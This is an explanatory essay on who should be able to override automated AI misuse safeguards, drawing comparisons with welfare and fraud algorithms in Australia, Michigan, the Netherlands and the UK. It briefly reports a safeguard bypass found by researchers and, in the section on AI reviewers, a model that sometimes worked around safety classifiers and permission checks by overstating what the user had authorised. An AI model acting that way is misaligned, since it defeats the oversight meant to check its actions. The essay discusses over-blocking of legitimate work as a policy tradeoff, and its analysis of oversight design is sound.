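# Who should hold override authority over automated AI misuse safeguards

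## What it means to override an AI safeguard

Companies that sell access to AI models run automated safeguards to detect or stop suspected misuse. These safeguards range from a refusal in a chat window to a ban on an account. A safeguard produces a false positive when it treats a legitimate request or user as misuse, and a false negative when it lets misuse through. An override is a human decision that replaces the automated one in a particular case, and override authority is the recognised power to make an override that takes effect. For example, a support agent who thinks a ban was a mistake but cannot lift it has no override authority.

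Welfare offices and border services argued over who should hold that kind of power long before chatbots existed. In public administration it is usually called discretion, meaning the freedom a rule leaves an official to decide a case on its facts. The question became pressing for AI companies in 2026. Models had grown so capable at hacking and biology that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began to block much ordinary professional work along with the dangerous requests.

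### The layers of a safeguard

The first safeguard is training, in which a developer teaches the model to decline some requests by itself. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide from early 2026, gives credential theft as an example. Such a refusal is part of the model's answer, so there is usually no separate decision on file for staff to reverse.

Classifiers are programs that sort a model's requests or outputs into allowed and suspect. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company makes its classifiers out of Claude models and runs several at once, each checking for one type of harm. When a classifier flags something, the mildest response is to add instructions telling the model to answer more carefully. Stronger responses are to block the request or send it elsewhere. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable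 models*, classifiers check every request to Fable 5.2, the company's most capable model on general release. Requests about offensive hacking techniques go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and many biology requests go to Opus 5. No model answers attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. The checks also cover files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a classifier.

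Many of these false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifier is working as intended when it fires on these requests, so a person who releases one is setting Anthropic's policy aside for one user rather than correcting a malfunction.

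The last layer monitors accounts over time. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries together to catch activity that looks suspicious only in bulk. It can warn a user, put an organisation on hold or ban the account. OpenAI has an intermediate step for some models: after a run of risky-looking requests, it may temporarily apply extra checks to everything the account sends, including questions unrelated to hacking or biology. Under the developer rules in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer can temporarily lose access if its suspicious traffic exceeds a threshold. If the customer has not labelled its end users individually, one user's activity may cause the whole organisation to lose access.

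Lifting one layer of safeguards leaves the others in place. For example, OpenAI warns security professionals it has already approved that they may still encounter system-level blocks and refusals from the model itself.

### Four acts that people call an override

The narrowest override is to release one blocked request. It affects one answer to one person, but nobody can take that answer back, and working attack code is easy to copy. The companies also provide less of a process for this override than for any other. A Claude user whose request triggers a classifier can edit it, retry, accept a weaker model or send feedback, which Anthropic uses to improve the classifier later. None of those steps sends the request to a person who can approve it. OpenAI likewise tells users that a thumbs-down does not immediately lift checks on their account.

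With an exemption, the company relaxes some safeguards in advance for an approved user or organisation. Anthropic does this for security professionals through its Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI does so through a scheme named Daybreak. The exemption applies to every request that the approval covers, from everyone the organisation gives a seat, until the company withdraws it. The reviewer approves a kind of work and a set of people, but never sees most of the requests that follow.

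Companies usually reinstate an account after an appeal, in which the affected person asks the company to review its decision. Anthropic reversed about 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, according to its transparency figures. A successful appeal gives the user the same access as every other user, but it doesn't change the classifier, so the same prompt may well trigger it again.

Changing the rule has the widest reach. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the written rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. The change benefited people who had never complained, as well as anyone with bad intentions whose questions fell inside the newly permitted area. Strictly speaking, a rule change is not an override,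 since it replaces the rule and not a decision under it, and an exemption is a borderline case. But a user who cannot get an answer will ask for any of the four, and a company that gives someone the power to do one of them has not necessarily given them the power to do the others.

### Loosening and tightening

Overriding a safeguard can mean allowing what it blocked, which is the case most discussions assume, or restricting what it allowed. For example, a reviewer may ban an account that the classifiers passed, or a government may decide that a safeguard its makers trusted is too weak.

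In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a stricter classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic says it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. A single decision to tighten restrictions had affected every user of both models, though few had any connection with the Amazon finding.

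An override that wrongly tightens a safeguard is usually easier to detect than one that wrongly loosens it. People who wrongly lose access often complain, but an attacker who gains access keeps quiet, so the mistake may surface months later or never. A company that judged its overrides only by complaints would become more lenient over time, while one that judged them only by attacks would become stricter.

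One answer is to let people override automated decisions in only one direction. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) works this way. According to Anthropic, a formula produces a score, and staff may raise the final rating if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they may not lower it. The scale rates techniques, not users, so it doesn't decide users' appeals. A provider could still apply the same rule to accounts by letting many people suspend an account but few restore it. The June shutdown is a reason for caution, because tightening safeguards can also harm people.

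### Who could hold the authority

Override authority could rest with at least seven kinds of holder, which differ in what they can see and what they stand to lose. The last column below is a judgement about incentives, which no company publishes.

| Possible holder | What it has to go on | What it probably wants |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent | The user's story, the error message, the state of the account | A quick answer and a satisfied customer |
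| Safety specialist | Attack patterns, flagged traffic, the classifier's weak points | Few missed attacks |
| Senior leader | Overall risk, revenue, public criticism | A product that sells and causes no disaster |
| Customer's administrator | Who the employee is and what job they are doing | Staff who can work, and no misuse traced to the firm |
| Government | Intelligence about attackers, little about individual users | National security, sometimes political advantage |
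| Outside body | The file that each side submits | Decisions it can defend as consistent |
| Another AI system | The text and account history that the provider feeds it | Nothing of its own; its output reflects its training |

Suppose a bank hires a penetration tester to break into its customer portal and report the weak points, under a contract that permits the attack. The tester finds a flaw and asks Fable 5.2 for code that exploits it, because the bank's engineers want proof before they take the portal offline. This work is dual-use, meaning it serves both defenders and attackers. Anthropic lists both penetration testing and exploit development as "high-risk dual use" and has said it expects to block them on Fable 5 until it can better restrict access to people it knows to be legitimate. By the company's reasoning, whether the job is honest or criminal depends on who does it and with whose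 permission. The code shows neither, and a contract pasted into the chat could be forged.

So the classifier fires, and the request goes to Opus 4.8, which has safeguards of its own and may block it as well.

A support agent can do little about a block. Under OpenAI's instructions, if a user fails verification for Daybreak, Support "cannot override the decision", grant access or explain the checks behind the result. An agent can confirm that the account has the right settings and record the details of the block. OpenAI invites users to contact Support when a clearly benign request keeps failing, but does not promise to unblock the request.

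The safety specialists are better placed. Anthropic's Safeguards team includes people who work on policy, enforcement and threat intelligence, and Anthropic names this team as the reviewer of appeals against bans. If Anthropic had also banned the tester's account, a specialist could read the account's history, ask for the contract and restore access, but could not tell from inside the company whether the bank had really signed it. The team could also recommend a narrower classifier, which would eventually help the tester but would also help any attacker who words a request the same way.

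Senior leaders are further removed from individual cases. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling severe risks, an internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. This process deals with whole models. An executive could presumably order an exception for one tester, but other customers who know an executive would then want one too. Leaders do respond to pressure from many users at once. Fortune (2026) reported that, after criticism, Anthropic agreed to make a safeguard on AI-development work in Fable 5 visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Until then, users could not easily contest the safeguard because it was hidden from them.

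The most useful fact is that the firm assigned this job, and the tester's own administrator knows it. Anthropic and OpenAI both make some use of that knowledge. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an approved organisation's administrators choose who gets a seat, and OpenAI leaves Daybreak switched off until an owner at the customer turns it on. But administrators can only give out access that the provider has granted. A tester who works alone can get only the lowest tier at Anthropic and cannot apply for the OpenAI tier meant for penetration testing. Even an approved firm needs further approval from Anthropic before it uses its access on a client's systems, such as the bank's.

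Anthropic announced an arrangement for large customers in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Automated monitoring sends flags about suspected misuse to the customer's own staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. The customer's staff can decide that a flag was a false positive, but this doesn't unblock anything because the arrangement leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

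A government can restrict or restore access to a model, though it would be unlikely to involve itself in a decision about one exploit for one bank. US officials approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations days before they lifted the wider controls, and they help review every new organisation that seeks the top tier of Anthropic's programme. Their decisions can also harm people like the tester. Dozens of security leaders warned that the June action could weaken American cyber defence, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

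An outside body, such as an ombudsman or an independent appeals panel, could ask the bank to confirm the contract and would have no sales to protect. It would probably be too slow for a two-week test, but it suits a ban better because the harm lasts as long as the ban.

Another AI system would decide fastest. Its decision would not count as an override under the definition used here, because no human makes it. But for some requests, OpenAI already has a second automated check, rather than a human reviewer, hold the response and then release or withhold it. Current models are weak in cases like the tester's. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 found that it accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. The company's monitoring also caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating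 what the user had authorised.

### The conflict

If none of these holders can act, the error stands. The tester goes back to slower tools or a less careful provider, and the bank waits longer to learn how bad its flaw is. A banned user loses more. In a forum post titled *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter for security jobs said that OpenAI closed their account after they entered candidates' résumés into ChatGPT, then rejected their appeal with a form letter. The recruiter suspected that no human had looked at the case. This is one side of the story, and OpenAI may have had other grounds for closing the account.

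Human review of a classifier's decision may not improve it. Reviewers with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, will uphold the classifier's mistakes and give them the added authority of human approval. Reviewers may also override a correct decision because of social engineering, which means deceiving a person into granting access or breaking a rule. Jailbreaks exploit a similar weakness in classifiers, but a reviewer with override authority gives attackers a second target, who may be sympathetic, rushed or eager to help.

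Suppose a provider told its support agents to release exploit code to anyone who credibly described a security testing contract. A legitimate tester would get an answer within the hour. But attackers would soon learn to describe such contracts credibly, and the policy against writing exploits for strangers would then stop only those who didn't claim to have a client.

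## Welfare and care systems that took the override away from staff

A provider that distrusts its staff's judgement could forbid them to override anything. Australia did roughly this in November 2025 with the system that decides how much home care the government will fund for an older person. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers into a long questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An algorithm then uses the answers to set the funding level, which the assessor cannot change even if they think it is wrong.

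These assessors may spend hours with the person they are assessing, so they know far more about their cases than a support agent at an AI company knows about a blocked user. The dispute is also mostly about consistency and money, and deception has played little part in it. A ban on overrides is therefore most likely to do harm here, where staff judgement is most useful.

### From an interview to a funding level

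The government pays outside organisations to do the assessments, under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. Officials explained the process at a Senate inquiry hearing in April 2026, which The Medical Republic covered in *What are human assessors good for*. An assessment can take up to three hours for clients with complex needs. Assessors do about 24% of assessments by phone.

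The assessor records the person's health, mobility and circumstances as coded answers, and can use 11 standard clinical instruments, such as a mobility index or a test of memory and reasoning. The algorithm then works through three layers, according to internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law. The first layer covers what the person can do unaided, and the second covers how well existing help meets their needs. The third covers "compounding factors", which make one person's care more complicated than that of someone with similar abilities and help. A departmental email describes this third layer as regression equations, which are formulas that weight several answers and combine them into a number. The Aged Care Rules, the regulations that define each funding level, set out the first two layers but not the equations.

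The output is a level in the Support at Home programme, a place in a more basic scheme, or a finding that the person qualifies for neither. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority, which determines how long they wait for the money.

The algorithm is designed to match expert opinion. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports that experts read assessment answers and estimated how much support each person would need. No study has shown how well the algorithm's results predict which services people will use or how they will fare. At best, then, it reproduces the estimate experts would make from the same answers without meeting the person.

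Assessors can also write free-text notes, but the algorithm does not use them. An official told the senators that feeding them in was "not practical". Suppose an assessor writes that a client's daughter, who does most of the caring, is about to move overseas. The note can shape the support plan the assessor writes afterwards, but it changes the funding level only if a coded question captures the same fact.

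Legally, a person still makes the decision. An official called an assessment delegate approves the level, but has to follow the criteria in the Rules. When Senator David Pocock asked what the point of the delegate was, Julia Atkinson, a senior official in the department, replied that the delegate checks whether the assessor has filled in the tool properly. Ministers have since defended the system as having plenty of human involvement. People do vouch for all the information entered into the tool, but they have no say over the result.

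### How the override disappeared

The override existed while the tool was in development. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors practised on actors playing older people. Atkinson told the Senate that the assessors could override the result. A national pilot followed in 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments.

The department hired Taylor Fry, a firm of actuaries, to judge whether the pilot data were good enough. The firm found the data suitable mainly for building a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions, and thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it determine anyone's funding. The scope of the review did not include whether the algorithm could be used without a human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also noted that fewer than 3% of participants had completed the depression and incontinence scales, probably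 because few met the criteria for them, and that assessors had seldom used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial.

According to The Medical Republic, the government decided to drop the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Assessors seem to have learned of it much later. In October 2025, departmental officials were still deciding how to explain the change, and they planned to phone the assessment organisations on the eve of the launch. In their talking points, officials said the new manual had "clarified" when staff could override the algorithm, but a question they prepared for themselves stated more bluntly, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, saw the change as a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions, HelloCare (2026) reported in June.

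The software kept its override button, and assessors could still use it to recommend residential care or short-term programmes, such as end-of-life support. They were not supposed to use it to move someone from one level of ongoing home care to another. If they did, the system would prompt them for a reason. The department would monitor how often this happened and raise it with the assessor's employer as part of managing the contract, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first.

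Not everyone accepted that the law required this. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, pointed out that the ban appeared in a user guide, while the rule it relied on, section 81-10, didn't mention overrides. Scarr sat on the Senate committee that had examined the Rules, and said nobody had suggested to it that such a ban would follow. The department answers that the Rules define each level too exactly to allow a different one. This is probably the better reading, since a rule that fixes the outcome needn't add that nobody may change it. Even so, a large transfer of authority went through the committee's review without its members noticing.

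### The case for taking it away

Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, told the Senate that the old system gave assessors so much discretion that people with similar needs got very different results, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 assessors approved roughly 20–25% of home care packages at level four, then the highest level, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. Pugh also said that some people had received more than they needed, and cited $4 billion that had built up unspent in their packages.

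The regional gap is good evidence that something was wrong. Some places have older or sicker populations, and some may have had a backlog of urgent cases, but differences in need probably don't explain such a wide range. The figures don't show which regions had it right. The algorithm corrected an unfairness if assessors in the 60% areas were too generous, but it may have spread unfairly low awards to those areas if assessors elsewhere were too strict. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people also leave funding unspent when they can't find a provider or are saving it for when their health gets worse.

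The government removed one source of inconsistency when it took the override away from staff. The algorithm treats the same answers in the same way, but two assessors may still answer differently about the same client. One may record that the client manages the shower with difficulty, and another that the client needs help. Open Forum made the related point that each of the 11 clinical instruments has its own error rate, and that the errors compound when the tool combines them.

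Ministers also say the new system is faster. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said in October 2026 that the median wait for an assessment had fallen to under a month from as long as ten months, according to The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026). That compares a typical wait now with one of the worst waits before. The Audit Office put the average in October 2025, just before the change, at 53.5 days. The improvement looks real but much smaller than Rae's comparison suggests. It is unclear how much of it came from banning overrides, since an override would take time only when an assessor disagreed with the system.

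### How often the algorithm is wrong

Nobody has published an error rate. Hal Swerissen, an emeritus professor of public health, estimated it at up to 1%, which SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* called conservative. Rae expects about half a million assessments this year, so a 1% error rate would affect about 5,000 people. Swerissen added that someone near the top of the scale who is placed one level too low loses four hours of care a week.

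The best-documented failures involve urgency ratings. John Wilson, aged 91, was granted funding at the second-highest level, worth $58,000 a year, but the priority algorithm rated the case low priority, which meant a ten-month wait. Wilson's daughter wrote to the minister several times, and the family paid for a ramp and a fall monitor out of their pensions. Wilson died in late April 2026, three weeks before the funding came through. In June the government created a separate route for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool repeatedly gave low priority to patients who were deteriorating fast.

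Susan Kurrle, who heads the professional society for geriatricians, told SBS News that some staff had resigned because they could do nothing about outcomes they thought were wrong. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool among the settings that may undermine the programme's purpose. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight essential.

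Both sides have used the number of reviews as evidence. Anyone unhappy with a result has 28 days to ask the department to look at it again, and the department has up to 90 days to reply. Over the first seven months the published counts grew as follows:

| Counts reported | Requests | Finalised | Changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2026 | 678 | Not given | 5 | The Nationals' *Labor's scandalous aged care failings called out* |
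| April hearing | About 800 | 181 | 24 | The Medical Republic |
| Early June | 989 | 606 | 132 | Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* |

The opposition's figure of 5 successes in 678 includes mostly people who were still waiting for an answer, so it isn't directly comparable with the 36% success rate the opposition quotes for reviews under earlier arrangements. The June figures are more useful, but they don't account for every request. Liao reports that of the 606 finalised requests, the department affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, applicants withdrew 215, and another 102 had no legal standing. That leaves 65 with no published outcome. There may be an unreported category, such as cases sent back for a new assessment, or the totals may come from different dates. SBS News dates the 989 requests to March rather than June, which suggests that the department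 counted requests up to one date and outcomes up to another. The accounts also disagree slightly about the old system, giving either 170 or 178 requests for 2024–25.

The missing cases matter because the success rate depends heavily on which requests are counted. The department changed 22% of all the decisions in finalised requests, but 59% of those in the 224 requests known to have ended in a ruling on the merits. If all 65 missing requests also ended in such a ruling, the true share for rulings on the merits is between 46% and 68%.

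HelloCare (2026) reported that in March Rae instead compared the 800 review requests with all assessments, more than 180,000, and noted that they were less than half a per cent. The health minister, Mark Butler, called the number of changed decisions "vanishingly small". Both were right about the arithmetic, but a frail person who has just waited weeks for an assessment may well accept a bad result rather than start another process, and nobody asks for a review because they got too much. Reviewers presumably have to apply the Rules too, so they could correct a wrong answer and rerun the algorithm, but could not replace a level that followed from correct answers. Little can therefore be inferred from the review numbers about how often the algorithm is wrong, except that mistakes are common in the cases of people who persist to a ruling.

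### The fight to bring the override back

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with only the governing Labor Party against it. The opposition, the Greens and Pocock jointly sponsored the bill. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, it would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. It would also give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believed the algorithm was wrong.

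An override for underestimates works only in the applicant's favour. That is humane, but treasuries fear this kind of discretion most, because assessors meet the client and not the taxpayer. Rae put the cost at $6–11 billion and said that waits would grow by about five months. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, called these claims unsubstantiated. They are hard to reconcile with the government's other statements. If $6 billion were the cost for one year's half a million assessments, it would average $12,000 per person assessed, so assessors would have to be raising levels all the time. Yet ministers also say that the tool fails only a few people. The cost would be more plausible if it were spread over many years.

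On the day of the vote Rae promised a different remedy. An assessment delegate who thinks the tool does not suit a case will be able to pass it to the head of the department, whose staff can then decide it by another method. Parliament legislated this route in October, and it starts on 11 January 2027. Rae has rightly said that escalation and override are "importantly different". An override lets the assessor or delegate change a result they disagree with, while escalation only lets them ask the department to change it, and only for people whose complex conditions the tool cannot properly assess. An ordinary client whose level merely looks too low may not qualify. AI companies make the same choice when they let a support agent pass on a blocked user's complaint but not act on it. Escalation lets the department keep such decisions consistent and count them, but it adds delay and leaves the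 decision to someone who has never met the person.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the federal government, went further and recommended a law allowing assessment delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. Unlike the Senate bill, that wording would not obviously limit them to raising a level. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the Ombudsman's report on the tool, which was published on 26 October. The report found that the department had run the assessment system unreasonably and had not explained to the public how answers turn into results. The department pointed to its large trials, but the Ombudsman replied that these had tried out older versions of the tool under the previous law. The Ombudsman did not check the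 algorithm's results for clinical accuracy, so the report's case for an override rests on fairness and good administration rather than a measured error rate.

The government accepted six of the ten recommendations but not this one. It has also ordered an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027. Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that a Senate committee's interim report in November again called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool. Yesil also warns that an override would not fix the flaws in the software. The committee's request suggests that the bill the Senate passed in July had still not become law by late November. The bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives, where Labor has enough votes to block it.

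### Robodebt and the power to stop a system

Critics of the tool often compare it to Robodebt, in which Australia's welfare agency demanded that many people repay debts they did not owe. The Ombudsman found that the aged care department had failed to comply with two recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023. One was to provide a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, explanations in plain language, and public access to the rules and algorithms. The other was to set up a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

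Robodebt began in 2015. Before then, when a person's annual tax record did not match the income they had reported every fortnight, a compliance officer investigated the difference and could ask the employer for payroll records. The new scheme moved most of this work to the person. The agency sent letters telling current and former recipients to explain the mismatch, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. If they did not reply or could not find their payslips, the agency spread their annual income evenly over the fortnights.

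This often produced debts that people did not owe. Suppose a person earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or $26,000, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gives $1,000 for every fortnight, including those when the person earned nothing and was entitled to full benefits. An officer with the payslips would have seen the mistake immediately, but the agency had removed that officer from the process. It pursued more than 400,000 people based on such averages.

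The Royal Commission's report describes how quite a few people could have stopped the scheme. Government lawyers advised in 2014, before it started, that averaging in this way did not fit the law, but senior officials went ahead without changing the law. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the agency in 2017 about the errors frontline staff were seeing. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because averages did not prove them, but the agency neither appealed nor changed its method. When the Ombudsman investigated, officials gave misleading answers about whether the scheme was legal. Ministers kept defending it. In November 2019, the government gave up debts based only on averaging when it faced a Federal Court case it could not win.

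Robodebt's averaging was unlawful from the start, so the right remedy was to end it. Overrides in individual cases would have helped only the people whose caseworkers noticed the problem. The aged care algorithm, by contrast, is lawful and may be right for most people, so correcting individual cases is a more natural remedy. But Robodebt also shows the risk of relying on appeals. Tribunal members overturned one debt after another, yet the method kept producing more because the people who could change it had no duty to respond to the pattern. An AI company that reverses thousands of bans on appeal could make the same mistake if nobody with the power to change the classifier studies why the bans were wrong.

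### Overrides that return as altered answers

Forbidding an override does not always prevent one. In *Displacement as Regulation* (2017), the legal scholar Jennifer Raso studied caseworkers at Ontario Works, the Canadian province's basic welfare programme. The province had introduced software that calculated eligibility and payments from what caseworkers entered. Raso found that some caseworkers changed their entries when they could see that the software would give a result they thought wrong, until it gave the result they thought right.

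The caseworkers were still using discretion, but they had moved it where managers and auditors could not see it. An openly recorded override shows what the software recommended, what the official decided instead and, in a good system, why. When a caseworker alters an input, the file looks like an ordinary case in which the software and the caseworker agreed. If the caseworker was helping a client whom the software would have treated unfairly, nobody learns that the software needs fixing. A caseworker doing a favour for a friend would leave exactly the same file. Raso studied how staff worked, so the study establishes that this happens but not how common it is.

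Assessors using Australia's tool seem likely to shade their answers too, though whether they already do is unknown. They choose every coded answer, and many of those answers are matters of judgement. In 2026 the department began showing assessors how particular information contributes to the result, and in October it published details of the classification algorithm. Both steps met a fair demand for openness, but they also make it easier to work out which answer would move a client up to the next level.

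Since 29 June there has also been an official way to change answers after seeing the result. Previously, the software locked an assessment once the assessor finalised it. Now a delegate can send it back to the assessor, who amends the answers and runs the algorithm again, as The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* explains. The department says this is for correcting errors and omissions. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called it "a potential workaround that creates extra inefficiencies". The change doesn't help a client whose answers are accurate but whose level is wrong, unless the delegate and the assessor agree to treat an accurate answer as an error.

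One advantage of the editing function over what Raso saw in Ontario is that delegates can view both the original and revised results. If the department keeps both, auditors could look for assessors whose corrections nearly always raise the funding level. This check would miss assessors who chose convenient answers the first time.

The department's monitoring similarly detects assessors who press the override button and record an honest reason, but misses those who quietly change "some difficulty" to "needs help". An AI provider could create the same problem by forbidding support agents to lift a ban while relying on them to record whether a user's documents looked genuine. An agent who felt sorry for the user could tick the box that would get the ban lifted. If agents could disagree openly, the provider could at least count how often they did. When senators asked how many times delegates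 had challenged the algorithm's result, the department could not tell them.

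## Fraud detection and immigration systems

Fraud investigators routinely deal with deception, which plays little part in disputes over home care. Some of the people a fraud system accuses are lying, and an honest claimant may tell officials the same story as a dishonest one. AI companies face the same difficulty when a blocked user says the request was legitimate. The two immigration systems described here had a different problem. Staff could disagree with the software, but the design made them less likely to do so.

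### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claimants' statements with employers' reports and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. Claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which reached a federal appeals court in 2019, alleged that some mismatches arose because the software spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt later did with annual income.

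MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If they didn't answer within ten days, the system issued a finding of fraud. The person had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. No employee had to look at the case first, so staff had no point at which to stop a mistake.

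Local reporters and lawyers exposed the errors. In autumn 2015 the agency said that employees would start double-checking the findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). This change did not help the people it had already accused. Under pressure from lawsuits and Congressman Sander Levin, the agency reviewed old cases. In its first review, it found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, Michigan Public (2016) reported.

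The 93% figure covers only the first batch of cases, though it is often quoted for the whole system. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it was reviewing about 28,000 more cases and had reversed 47.5% of those it had reached that year. By its final count in August 2017, it had reversed 85% of roughly 40,000 findings that the computer made alone, and 44% of roughly 22,600 in which staff had played some part. The 44% reversal rate shows that some human involvement did not guarantee a sound decision, but the gap between the two rates doesn't measure exactly what staff contributed, because they may have handled different kinds of cases.

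The agency also had a financial reason not to look too closely. Michigan Public reported that the fund holding its penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that legislators had just taken $10 million from it to balance the state budget.

Compensation took much longer than the reversals. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), claimants argued before the Michigan Supreme Court that the agency had violated their right to due process, or fair procedure before the state takes something away. The ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency* explains that the ruling lets most people whose state constitutional rights are violated sue Michigan for money. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement three months after the ruling, seven years after the claimants sued.

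MiDAS could also be too lenient. During the pandemic, some people used false documents to obtain special federal benefits. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that MiDAS was not programmed to rule on that kind of fraud, so it could not impose the penalties. If staff could have issued findings outside the software, they would have caught some of these cases. The agency said it would replace its old technology (*UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*, 2023).

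### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials handled the cases themselves, and most of the harm came from a strict rule. The tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked their entitlement later. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not document the last €500 of their own share might owe all €10,000. The authority also labelled many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan.

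From 2013, a model scored parents' applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the model counted a lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor and that officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. An official who knows only that a file is "high risk" cannot judge whether the suspicion is reasonable, and will probably keep looking until they find something.

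For years the authority insisted that the law required full recovery, and the Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, agreed. In October 2019 the court abandoned that interpretation and held that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount. The law had therefore given officials more discretion than they or the courts had recognised.

The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, the tax authority, the courts, and parliament, which had passed the law. In 2017 the National Ombudsman had recommended compensation for 232 families, and Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, had advised that the authority acted unlawfully in the same group of cases. Managers disregarded the advice. Parents, their lawyers, journalists and two members of parliament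 kept pursuing the matter until the government resigned in January 2021. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

### The UK child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also pays child benefit, mostly to people who live in the UK. Some claimants move abroad without telling HMRC. In 2024 HMRC ran a pilot in which the Home Office, the interior ministry, compared a random sample of 200,000 claimants with airline passenger records and picked out those who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more. The UK National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains why these records were unreliable on their own. They showed planned journeys, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure. They also left out ferries and trains, so someone who flew to France and came home by sea could appear never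 to have returned.

In the pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records and dropped 12% of the matches because the claimant still had a job in the UK. HMRC then suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them for proof of residence. It found 61% of them ineligible and judged the pilot a success, but it had also stopped payments to about 1,400 people who were entitled to them.

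The full scheme began in August 2025 without the payroll check. The experienced staff were not yet available, and HMRC thought the check required too much judgement for the temporary workers who replaced them. Operational and policy staff had decided to leave it out at a workshop in May, and no senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole. The travel data also went back five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the launch. As a result, the matching picked out some parents for absences that ended before their child was born. HMRC sent claimants a 73-question form about travel to most European countries.

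HMRC suspended 23,794 claims by October. It told the auditors that these decisions were not automated, because a member of staff made each suspension. But those staff lacked the payroll information that would have exposed many of the errors, so their involvement added little to the computer match.

The errors surfaced through phone calls, which rose sharply in October, and then through the press and MPs. Formal complaints about child benefit did not rise, so managers who watched only complaints would have missed the problem. Residents of Northern Ireland were especially exposed to these errors, because many fly out of the UK and come home through Dublin and across the land border. HMRC investigated 826 of these residents and found that 744 were eligible.

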